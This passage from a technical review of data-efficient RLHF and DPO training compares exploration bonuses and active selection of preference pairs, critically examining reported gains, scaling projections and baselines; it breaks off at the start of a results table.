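The policy learns from the single estimate. For each labelled prompt, it trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the 16 responses. The system then generates 16 responses to each of 64 new, unlabelled prompts. For each of these prompts, it pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest, again using estimated rewards. So the simulator has labelled only one in four of the pairs the policy trains on.

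SEA uses the same pair to train the reward model and to update the policy, so an uninformative contrast between the two responses weakens the policy's update. In the Gemma experiment, the labelled pair mainly trains the reward model, and the policy gets clear contrasts from the other three pairs whichever pair infomax chooses. That may be why infomax works well here after falling behind in the Gemini Nano experiment. The candidates also come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer of them are poor responses whose ranking hardly matters.

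### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues update the policy with a variation of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that adjusts the probability of each sampled response according to a signal. With their addition, the change in the weights is proportional to

(signal + nudge) × gradient of log π(y | x)

The gradient is the direction of weight change that makes the response more likely. The reward model supplies a signal, which moves the weights in that direction if it is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The nudge is a small positive constant, which the researchers call affirmative because it always favours the sampled response.

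Suppose the better response in a pair has a signal of 0.3 and the worse one −0.3. A nudge of 0.05 changes these to 0.35 and −0.25. The policy still learns to prefer the better response, but it raises that response a little more strongly than it lowers the other.

Asghari and colleagues introduced the nudge to prevent "tanking", their term for a collapse in performance that they say is common during RLHF. The nudge may help by counteracting the drift seen in offline DPO, where both responses in a pair can become less likely.

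In REINFORCE, a constant added to every signal cancels out on average if the responses are random samples from the current policy, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one and can't all rise together. But in this experiment the system picks most of the pairs for their high or low estimated reward, or for the ensemble's disagreement, so the constant need not cancel.

The researchers needed the nudge to get the gains from online learning, which matters for interpreting the results. With a less stable update, an experiment could show fresh data doing harm, even with the same labels and selection rule.

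### How much of the tenfold saving comes from exploration

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the infomax version matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels make about 310 updates.

The online version without infomax could separate the effect of exploration from that of fresh data, but Asghari and colleagues only plot its results and give no number for its label efficiency. According to The Weekly Salt, the curves show that periodic training and plain online training both help, but neither matches online training with infomax. If so, fresh data and exploration each account for part of the tenfold saving in labels.

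SEA provides a rough guide to the split. If its two-to-fivefold saving over random pairs carried over to Gemma, online training would account for the remaining factor of two to five. Exploration's share could be smaller, because SEA's saving includes the effect of synthetic labels, or larger, because the Gemma experiment has a better reward model and a bigger ensemble. This estimate comes from a different model, task and training method, and replacing it would require a label count for the plain online curve.

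Even the gap between the two online versions can't be attributed to exploration alone, because their reward heads differ. The infomax version estimates reward with a head that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, while the other versions use a single linear layer. A more flexible head could learn a better reward function from the same labels, even with randomly chosen pairs. Training the plain online version with the larger head would show how much this matters.

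It is also unclear how much of infomax's advantage depends on learned uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks for a comment about drinking water to be classified as positive or negative, without reasons. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labeling it would be a waste. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral." In a second example, about an order that restricted private ownership of gold, the pair with the least disagreement was two nearly identical sentences, while the two responses with the most disagreement reasoned quite differently.

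These are sensible choices, but the researchers produced them with the ensemble's initial weights, before any training on labels. At that stage the members disagree only because their random networks respond differently to different text, so Infomax begins as a rule for picking dissimilar responses. It becomes active exploration in the full sense only as training on labels reduces disagreement about the differences the ensemble has already learned. Comparing Infomax with a version that kept the initial ensemble throughout training would show how much this learning adds.

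Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because the simulator relies on a private Google model and the paper omits details needed to rebuild the system. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, published their code. Google seems to have found practical uses for this line of work. Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy*, a profile of the researcher who founded DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team, reports that Google products use the team's technology to adapt language models to human feedback, but it doesn't specify which methods the products use or how many labels those methods save.

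Later work has also tried to reduce the computation needed for online training without using an ensemble. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DOTA, which estimates from gradients how much each preference pair would contribute to the model's performance. It generates responses for only a small subset of the prompts. On three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut computation to a third without making training less effective. This saving can't be compared with the tenfold figure, which refers to labels, but it addresses the main drawback of methods that generate 16 or 20 responses for each label.

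### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion labels with offline training. They did not train on either number. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended both curves:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w(n) is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the formula gives a win rate of 50%, and b determines how fast the win rate approaches 100%. Using ten times as many labels multiplies the gap between the win rate and 100% by 10^(−b). A gap of 30 percentage points falls to about 24 if b is 0.1 and to about 19 if b is 0.2.

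The two matching points that the paper reports are enough to work out how different the two curves must be. Two methods have the same win rate when their values of (n/a)^b are equal. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log(offline labels) = (b_infomax / b_offline) × log(infomax labels) + a constant

Between the first match and the second, the number of labels rises from 20,000 to a million for infomax, a factor of 50, and from 200,000 to a billion for offline training, a factor of 5,000. The ratio of the exponents is therefore log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2. Infomax needed fewer than 20,000 labels for the first match, so the true ratio may be slightly lower. With 15,000 labels, it would be 2.0.

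Because of this ratio, the projected saving grows about 15-fold with each tenfold increase in the number of labels. It would be 66-fold at 100,000 labels and 15,000-fold at ten million. The experiment measured a tenfold saving at one win rate, and the rest of the projection depends on the two exponents staying constant. For offline training, they would have to stay constant up to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels used in the experiment.

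The formula also assumes that both methods would reach a 100% win rate with enough labels. This is a strong assumption, because the starting model already gives the best possible answer to some prompts. For example, if it correctly answers a question about sentiment with the single word "Positive", a better policy can only tie. If a fifth of the prompts were like this, no policy could get above 90%. On the other prompts, the win rate under Bradley-Terry scores stays below 100% for any finite difference in reward, and a 9-billion-parameter model has limits that more labels can't remove.

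A lower ceiling would greatly change the projection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a win rate of 70% after 20,000 labels and 75% after 200,000. The same kind of curve reaches 85% after about 130 million labels if the ceiling is 100%, and after 1.3 billion if the ceiling is 90%. If the ceiling is 85%, the curve never reaches it. All three curves pass through the same two measured points, so those points can't show which ceiling is right. The two methods could also have different ceilings, in which case the saving might level off, or become infinite because offline training never reaches the target win rate.

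Bandit theory might explain an exponent ratio of about two. The rate is 1/√n without KL regularization (an exponent of 0.5) and 1/n with it (an exponent of 1). If offline training followed the slower rate and infomax the faster one, the ratio would be exactly two, and the saving would keep growing with the number of labels.

The data don't identify such a change. Exponents of 0.05 and 0.11 also have a ratio of 2.2, and neither corresponds to a rate in the theory. The theoretical rates describe the training objective with its KL penalty, whereas Asghari and colleagues fitted win rates. The faster rate also doesn't require active exploration, since Zhao and colleagues proved it for a method that uses no uncertainty estimates. If the offline and infomax curves do keep diverging, fresh data could be the reason. The projection also leaves out the comparison between infomax and plain online training,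 where bandit theory predicts that infomax's advantage will shrink.

A much smaller experiment could test whether the curves diverge as projected. If the ratio is 2.2, 40,000 labels with infomax should match about 900,000 with offline training, a 23-fold saving instead of a tenfold one. Simulated labels are cheap enough for this. Including the plain online version would show whether the saving grows because of fresh data or exploration.

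## Exploration bonuses added to the training objective

When good responses almost never appear in the candidate pool, better selection can't help, and training has to change what the policy generates. An exploration bonus is a term added to the training loss for this purpose. With DPO, the bonus doesn't need an ensemble, because DPO expresses rewards through the policy's probabilities.

### Optimism as one extra term

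XPO, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, starts from the equation behind DPO:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + V(x)

V(x) is the prompt term that cancels in DPO. It is also the highest score any policy could reach on the training objective for prompt x if r were the true reward. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, an optimistic learner therefore favors one with a high V.

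Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), who developed a similar method called VPO in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, give the simplest way to calculate V from the policy. Labels reveal only differences in reward, so the learner can shift all the rewards until responses from the reference policy have an average reward of zero. Averaging the equation over those responses then leaves

average V = −β × average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

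The reference probabilities are fixed, so raising V means lowering the average of log π(y | x) over reference responses. XPO therefore minimises

DPO loss + α × sum of log π(ỹ | x)

where each ỹ is a response from the reference policy and α sets the strength of the bonus. In words, the extra term makes the responses that the starting model would have given less likely, as far as the labels allow.

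Suppose the starting model gives responses A and B a probability of 49.5% each and response C 1%. β is 0.2, the labels show that A and B are equally good, and no pair has included C. The labels are equally consistent with C having the same reward as A and B or a reward higher by 1. If the rewards are the same, the best policy is the starting model, which gives its own responses an average log-probability of −0.74. If C's reward is higher, the best policy gives C a probability of 60%, and the average log-probability it gives the starting model's responses is −1.60. Both policies have the same DPO loss, but the bonus favours a lower average, so training selects the second. In the next round, 84% of pairs sampled from that policy contain C, so if C is actually poor, the labels will soon show it.

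Xie and colleagues also prove that ordinary online DPO can fail without an exploration bonus. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and the other 0.5, and the reference policy very rarely produces the better one. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least 0.125 below the best value for e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds, or about 260 if β is 0.02 and 134,000 if β is 0.01. XPO's guarantee doesn't contain this exponential in 1/β.

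### What the bonus does during training

The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the policy with the lowest total loss. In practice, training takes small gradient steps, and the bonus's gradient averages to zero at the start, when the policy is still the one that wrote the responses. This happens for the same reason that a constant added to the reward has no average effect in REINFORCE. In the example above, nothing would initially move the policy towards C.

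Once the labels have moved the policy, the bonus amplifies the change. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives the gradient of nearly the same term, which its method, SELM, uses. The term lowers the probability of each response sampled from the policy, weighted by π_ref/π. This weight is 2 for a response whose probability has halved during training and 0.5 for one whose probability has doubled. The paper describes this as favouring responses with high potential rewards, but the reward is the one implied by the policy itself, and the term doesn't measure how uncertain that reward is.

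The bonus also lowers the probability of sampled responses, which is the opposite of the affirmative nudge that Asghari and colleagues needed to keep online training from collapsing. Cen and colleagues reverse the bonus's sign for offline training, where they want caution instead of optimism. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, offline DPO became much less accurate after 1,000 updates, while VPO with the reversed sign kept its accuracy. The same term can therefore change how well a policy learns from fixed data, without any exploration.

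In XPO's main experiment the bonus was also very weak. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1 and α to 0.00001 in the first round. At the start of training, DPO changes the log-probability of each response in a pair with a weight of β/2, or 0.05. That is 5,000 times the weight of the bonus in the published loss. The bonus's effect can still build up, because it always pushes in the same direction.

### Counts, win probabilities and past comparisons

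*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces COPO, a method that gives the policy a larger bonus for responses the learner has seen less often. The bonus is 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the learner has seen the response and λ is a small constant. Exact counts would be useless because a language model rarely writes the same response twice, so COPO estimates N with a small network.

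Each time a response appears, COPO flips a set of coins, records the results as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them from the language model's internal features. If a response has appeared once, the network can memorise its flips, and the average squared prediction is 1. If it has appeared four times, with new flips each time, the best prediction is the average of the flips, whose expected square is 1/4. COPO takes the square root to get the bonus, which is therefore half as large after four appearances as after one. Similar responses have similar features, so a new response that resembles old ones also gets a lower bonus.

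SE-POPO addresses a different weakness, the factor e^(2R) in XPO's bound on the final policy's shortfall. R is the largest possible reward, and the factor is about 22,000 if R is 5. It reflects how little a comparison reveals when one response is far better than the other. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen et al., 2025) bases the bonus on the predicted probability of winning instead of the reward, so a response that already wins easily gains little from a still higher reward. It also periodically updates the policy that supplies the opposing responses, which keeps the compared responses closer in quality. The number of labels required by its guarantee grows only polynomially with R.

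Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that most earlier bonuses are noisy because they are averages over the current policy's responses but must be estimated from past comparisons, which cover few of the possible responses. After a few misleading labels, the policy may stop producing a good type of response, and the mistake can last for many rounds. Their method, DEPO, estimates the uncertainty about a pair from how well past comparisons cover it, using the same matrix formula as Das and colleagues, and adds this uncertainty to the predicted reward gap before converting the gap into a win probability.

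The practical version of DEPO weakens this idea considerably. To save computation, it evaluates the bonus only on past pairs. The policy can't change the uncertainty of these pairs, so the uncertainty can only rescale how strongly the bonus acts on each past response. At the recommended setting, it adds about 0.02 to the reward gap of a typical pair, which changes the strength by at most 2%. The published training formula also has the opposite sign to the bonus it approximates, which may be a misprint. Unless the code differs from the formula, the uncertainty estimate can hardly explain a large gain.

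### Gains over iterative DPO

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for all six methods after three rounds. The baseline is iterative DPO with the same number of prompts. "Llama 3 8B SFT" is the model that Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on instructions, and PairRM is a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The Zephyr runs began with an extra round of ordinary DPO. The results marked "re-run" come from Zhang, Tang and colleagues, who trained XPO and SE-POPO (listed as POPO) alongside DEPO.

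| Method | Starting model | Rounds | Labeller | Iterative DPO | With bonus | Gain over iterative DPO | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama 3 8B SFT | 3 | 8B preference model | 27.3 | 29.4 | +2.0 | +20.3 |
| XPO, re-run | Llama 3 8B SFT | 3 | 8B reward model | 36.1 | 38.2 | +2.1 | +28.0 |
| SELM | Zephyr 7B SFT | 1 + 3 | PairRM | 22.2 | 24.3 | +2.1 | +16.2 |
| SELM | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3 | PairRM | 33.2 | 34.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
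| VPO | Zephyr 7B SFT | 1 + 3 | PairRM | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 | +14.1 |
| COPO | Zephyr 7B SFT | 1 + 3 | PairRM | 22.2 | 26.9 | +4.7 | +18.9 |
| COPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3 | PairRM | 33.2 | 35.5 | +2.4 | +12.6 |
| SE-POPO, re-run | Llama 3 8B SFT | 3 | 8B reward model | 36.1 | 40.1 | +4.0 | +29.9 |
| DEPO | Llama 3 8B SFT | 3 | 8B reward model | 36.1 | 41.6 | +5.4 | +31.3 |

The last column can make a bonus look much more effective than it is. For example, the introduction to the SELM paper reports a gain of 16.24 points with Zephyr, but iterative DPO alone accounts for 14.18 of those points. Across the table, iterative DPO provides between three quarters and all of the improvement over the starting model.

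Gains of about two points are also hard to distinguish from chance. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the win rate by 3 to 4 points. SELM's scores are averages over three runs, which reduces this noise. But VPO and COPO use the DPO scores from the SELM paper as their baseline, so their gains also include any differences between the research groups' training runs.

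The strength of the bonus also matters. With Llama 3, COPO ended at 33.8, 35.5 or 34.8 depending on α, compared with 33.2 for DPO. DEPO was more sensitive. Its win rate, judged by the labelling model on prompts like those used in training, was 74.1% at the default strength and 72.4% at twice that, compared with 72.5% for DPO. At a tenth of the default strength, DEPO should have performed much like DPO, but its average reward was −3.89, compared with −2.36 for DPO and −1.94 for DEPO at the default. This suggests that runs can differ by more than the gain that Zhang, Tang and colleagues attribute to the bonus.

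Generating more responses per prompt, a simpler change, can rival adding a bonus. XPO used its bonus with two responses per prompt, while Dong and colleagues trained on the best and worst of eight without a bonus. When Xie and colleagues tested both final models, Dong and colleagues' model scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7 to 29.4), and XPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 to 23.1). XPO needed only a quarter as many generated responses, so the bonus may be useful where generation takes a lot of compute, but these results don't show that it finds responses a larger pool would miss.

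### Three large rounds instead of many small ones

The basic guarantees apply to a learner that adds one pair per round and then updates its policy. The proofs for VPO and COPO extend to larger batches, and Xie and colleagues state that XPO's guarantee also allows fewer rounds with more pairs. But a batch of 20,000 pairs mostly improves the estimates for responses the current policy already produces. To discover something new, the learner needs to try an unusual response, see the label and adjust. In a three-round run, the bonus can influence the data only twice, because the first batch comes from a policy trained without it and no labels are collected after the third update.

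SELM, VPO and COPO further limit the exploration bonus's influence. For each prompt, the policy generates one new response, and PairRM ranks it against two existing responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The best and worst of the three form the training pair. If the new response ranks second, both responses in the pair come from UltraFeedback.

XPO's theoretical algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues call this detail important because drawing both from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small. Their experiment nevertheless drew both from the current policy, so Li and Yan's counterexample for VPO is the more relevant one. This choice may be sensible in practice. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried both kinds of pair with DEPO, the win rate after three rounds was 92.5% with pairs from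 the current policy and 91.7% with pairs that matched an earlier policy with the reference policy. The average reward differed more, at 0.21 compared with −2.63.

The experiment also used a β of 0.1, slightly above the range in which Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail (up to about 0.087 when rewards are at most 1). The labeller's rewards may have a different scale, so this doesn't settle whether exploration was necessary, but nothing in the experiment shows that the starting model rarely produced good responses.

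Cen and colleagues came closer to the theory with simulated bandits, using 10 or 50 actions, collecting five labels per round and averaging 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly higher regret than the version without a bonus for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later. They also trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts, updating it online with labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but eventually overtook it, and the stronger of two bonuses did better in direct comparisons. These results fit the expected pattern of worse performance early and better performance later. In the fully online system of Liu and colleagues, however, XPO fell behind random selection at the two larger model sizes.

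COPO needs more adaptation for such a setting. *AERO* (2026) includes a version of COPO that discards the existing UltraFeedback responses, samples only from the current policy, and continually updates the counting network from recent responses.

Theory also predicts that exploration helps most where good responses are rare. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested this roughly with programming problems, running the code to determine which of two programs was better. DEPO solved 4.9 percentage points more of the easy problems than iterative DPO, 4.3 more of the medium ones and 1.0 more of the hard ones. The gain was smallest on hard problems, which doesn't support the prediction, though correct programs may have been so rare there that neither method could find enough of them.

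### Exploration or a better loss

The results after each round help distinguish these explanations. If the bonus works by improving the data, it should make no difference in the first round, when every method trains on responses from the same starting policy. If it acts as a regularizer that improves learning from the same pairs, the gain should already appear in that round. The next table gives each method's gain over iterative DPO after the same number of rounds.

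| Method and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3 8B SFT | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| SELM, Zephyr | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM, Llama 3 8B Instruct | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| VPO, Zephyr | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| COPO, Zephyr | +5.9 | +5.1 | +4.7 |
| COPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct | +2.8 | +0.4 | +2.4 |

COPO's gain was largest in the first round, so better exploration can't explain most of it. The count term may improve the loss, or the training runs may differ from the borrowed baseline in some other way.

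The gains from XPO and SELM look more like the result of exploration, since they appear only in later rounds. Xie and colleagues set α to zero in XPO's third round, so its final update was ordinary DPO and any advantage had to come from the earlier rounds, through either the data or the weights. A two-point gain is too small to confirm such an advantage, given the variation between seeds. Training ordinary DPO on the responses collected by XPO, and XPO on those collected by DPO, would separate the effects of the data and the weights.

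The results of the re-run were mixed. On prompts like those in training, DPO, XPO, SE-POPO and DEPO all had win rates between 62.4% and 62.6% after one round, and between 72.5% and 74.1% after three. On the AlpacaEval prompts, with the same model as judge, SE-POPO and DEPO were already about two points ahead of DPO after one round.

### Measurements of novelty and coverage

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the bonus's effect on rewards. They didn't directly test whether it makes the policy write responses that earlier data didn't cover. A stronger bonus shifted SELM's responses towards higher PairRM scores. SELM also gave both the winning and losing responses in held-out pairs a higher implied reward than DPO did. The implied reward is the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, so this means only that SELM made these existing responses more likely, relative to its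 reference, than DPO did.

Bai and colleagues tracked the average count bonus during COPO's training. With a large α, the policy collected novel responses in the first two rounds, and the bonus fell in the third. With a small α, novelty grew more gradually. This shows that α affects what the policy writes, but they varied only the bonus strength and didn't plot ordinary DPO for comparison. They also suspect that the bonus encourages longer responses, since the counting network can score a longer response as novel even when its ideas are no better. With Zephyr, average length rose from 1,655 to 1,739 in the last round, while the length-adjusted win rate fell from 27.2 to 26.9.

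Zhang, Tang and colleagues made the only comparison of coverage across methods. They represented each pair by 512 features and measured how evenly the collected pairs varied across them. The pairs effectively covered 73% of the dimensions with DPO, 75% with XPO, 77% with SE-POPO and 81% with DEPO. The ten most important directions accounted for 69% of the variation with DPO and 59% with DEPO.

Both measures favour DEPO, but as defined they can't both be correct. If ten directions account for 59% of the variation, the effective number of dimensions is at most 29, which is 6% of 512 and far below the reported 81%. The ranking may still be right if one measure uses a different formula from the published one. Even then, broader coverage of a model's internal features could come from varied wording or length, or from better answers.

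## Active selection of training pairs in DPO, tested against random selection

A rule for choosing pairs can also use the reward implied by a DPO policy's own probabilities, so it needs neither an ensemble nor a separate reward model. Such a rule can be compared fairly cleanly with random selection, because both can use responses from the same policy and the same training method. The proposed rules differ on whether to label the pairs for which the policy predicts the preferred response with the most confidence or the least.

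### Pairs with the largest implied margin

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, introduced APL, the method that Liu and colleagues later re-ran alongside SEA. In its full version, each round works as follows:

1. The policy samples eight responses to each of thousands of prompts. APL keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the policy's responses are least predictable.
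2. The policy writes two responses to each remaining prompt. APL calculates their margin, which is the absolute difference between their implied rewards.
3. GPT-4 labels the 128 pairs with the largest margins.
4. Training starts again from the original model and uses all the labels collected so far.

Muldrew and colleagues trained two models of about 0.8 billion parameters. One learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the other learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the reviews with the original model's and the summaries with ones written by people. The win rates are averages over nine runs:

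| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit posts | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit posts | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit posts | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
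| Reddit posts | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, the combined rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768. On Reddit posts, the margin rule did better with 384 labels than random selection did with 512. These results suggest that active selection needs at least a third fewer labels on film reviews and at least a quarter fewer on Reddit posts, although most of the standard errors are around one point. Entropy alone added little, and estimating it takes a lot of computation. On Reddit posts, it required 65,536 sampled responses to help choose 128 pairs. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

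A large margin means that the policy is confident about which response will win, so this rule does the opposite of seeking uncertainty. The idea is to find pairs that the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order. DPO's update on a pair is proportional to

sigmoid(implied reward of the loser − implied reward of the winner)

DPO's gradient gives a pair with a margin of 2 a weight of 0.88 if the policy has the order wrong and 0.12 if it has the order right. With a margin of 0, the weight is 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues examined the pairs that the margin rule had chosen and found many that the policy had confidently ranked in the wrong order.

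The rule therefore depends on the policy making many such mistakes. If the policy's predictions were well calibrated, it would be wrong on only 12% of pairs with a margin of 2, and the average update strength would be 0.21, less than half that for a pair with no margin. The rule also can't help in the first round, because the policy still equals the reference and every margin is zero. This explains why all the methods perform about equally with 128 labels. The rule works best after the policy has learned enough to form strong predictions but before most of them are correct.

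The labeller also has to be reliable, because a label that contradicts a confident prediction may be the labeller's mistake. Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer over 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 60%, so they used GPT-4.

### Pairs that the policy finds hard to call

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, label the pairs with small margins instead. When the margin is above a threshold, their method skips the labeller and trains the policy on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label. For a related bandit algorithm with linear rewards, they prove that the number of labels needed is of order d²/Δ², however many prompts arrive. Here d is the number of features, and the best response to every prompt is assumed to be better than all inferior ones by at least Δ. The proof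 doesn't cover the language-model version, which measures uncertainty by the margin.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public set of about 62,000 pairs of existing responses and tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Training | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, part of the data | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all the data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
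| Small margins labelled, pseudo-labels for the rest | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Small margins labelled, the rest dropped | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

Ji, He and Gu report better performance than DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO also came within 0.06 points of its final score with little more than half the labels, so this test hardly depends on the number of labels. The partial DPO run is the closest thing to a random baseline, and choosing pairs with small margins but without pseudo-labels did slightly worse than that run, so any gain came from the pseudo-labels.

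Even that gain is narrow. The method beat full DPO by 3.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but was 0.3 points worse on average across the other five benchmarks. Lowering the threshold reduced the number of labels to 16,000, but the method's score on school mathematics problems fell to 20.4, below the starting model's 27.9. Training the policy on many of its own predictions seems to have changed it in ways that the labels would not have supported.

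*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives a better reason to label close pairs. Suppose one pair has an estimated reward gap of 3, give or take 2, and another has a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but we can already tell which response in that pair is almost certainly better. In the second pair, either response could be better. D-optimal design and similar methods use only the width of the uncertainty, so they tend to choose the first pair. The paper's rule chooses the second because its range includes zero. The paper reports better sample efficiency than existing methods on real preference data, but the experiments trained a reward model, so they don't show that the rule would help DPO.

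The value of labelling close pairs depends on how the labels will be used. With a reward gap of 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, and establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 labels on that pair alone. Labels on similar pairs would reduce that number, but choosing the wrong response would lose only 0.1 in reward. The goal in the paper's theory is to rank every pair correctly, whereas a policy mainly needs to avoid responses that are clearly worse. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) favours pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide range of responses.

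*Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria et al., 2025) selects training pairs using a measure from finance. An investment's Sharpe ratio is its average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. Here the return is the size of the training update that a label would cause. One version of the method treats both possible labels as equally likely, and the other uses the probabilities implied by the policy.

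For an ordinary DPO update, this ratio is highest for close pairs. With a margin of 2, the two possible updates have strengths of 0.12 and 0.88, so the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.38 and the ratio is 1.3. With a margin of 0.2, the strengths are 0.45 and 0.55, and the ratio is about 10. The rule therefore tends to select pairs whose update would be about equally strong whichever response won. Using limited human preference data from several real-world datasets, Belakaria and colleagues report win rates up to 5% higher than the baseline's. That is the best case, so the typical gain is smaller. The win rates were measured against the responses that people had preferred in those datasets.

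### Pairs unlike those already labelled

The margin describes each pair separately, so a rule based on it can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, address this by applying D-optimal design to the policy's last layer. Their score for a pair is

β² × p(1 − p) × φᵀ H⁻¹ φ

Here φ is the difference between the two responses' features, H summarises the pairs chosen so far, and p is the policy's predicted probability that the first response wins. The middle factor is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The last factor is large when the two responses differ in ways that earlier pairs did not. The rule therefore favours unfamiliar pairs with uncertain outcomes. Das and colleagues' practical method includes the last factor but not the middle one.

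Kveton and colleagues tested the rule on 5,000 prompts with two existing responses each, using two small language models and budgets of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 labels. They compared it with random selection, APL's margin rule and Das and colleagues' method. They also tested a version of the rule that had access to all the labels before choosing, and models trained on its selections were clearly the best at assigning high probability to the preferred responses. Because this version needs every label in advance, it can reduce the computation needed for training but not the number of labels.

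The version that collected labels as it went was only among the best three of the five methods at the larger budgets. No method had a clear advantage in the share of pairs ranked correctly, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to many responses being of similar quality. The methods also had little room to differ at the budget of 4,096 labels for 5,000 pairs, where any two must share at least 78% of their choices. The experiment generated no new responses and didn't measure win rates, so it provides little evidence about whether the selection rule would improve a policy's writing.

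*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula but replaces the features with gradients. A response's gradient describes how the policy's weights would have to change to raise that response's implied reward. A pair scores high if the difference between its two gradients points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered, so that its label would change the policy in a new way. A 7-billion-parameter model has far too many weights for this calculation, so the method uses gradients only for a small set of added weights and compresses them to 8,192 numbers. It also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because response length would otherwise affect which pairs are chosen.

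In each round, the current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, and each method chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length, with models of 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters. A reward model labelled the chosen pairs and scored the final responses to 100 prompts per task. ActiveDPO's responses generally received higher average rewards than those from random selection, APL and Das and colleagues' method. The comparison with random selection is the most useful, because Lin and colleagues ran Das and colleagues' method without generating new responses.

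The advantage varied by setting. In one, ActiveDPO ended about level with the other methods, and Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models and noisy data. APL did well on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 it started well and then fell behind random selection. Lin and colleagues suggest that the policy already ranked more and more of the large-margin pairs correctly, which is the weakness that the calculation for a calibrated policy predicts.

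They also found that the best training data depends on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different halves of a dataset, then trained each copy on three sets of preference pairs. One set gave the best result for one copy and the worst for the other. This is a good argument for using the policy itself to choose pairs, although it doesn't show which signal from the policy to use.

### Random selection and APL on newer models

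Oh and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of APL with random selection. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction tasks. Each dataset had 10,000 examples. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses in the data, then trained with online DPO for 625 steps. With 64 pairs per step and four updates on each pair, each run used 10,000 labels.

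The labellers ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to GPT-5. Beaver, another of the reward models, specialises in safety, and Skywork is a stronger general one. In each setting, the same model supplied the labels and judged the trained policy against its starting model. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether training had damaged the model's general abilities. The harmlessness results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

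| Labeller | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
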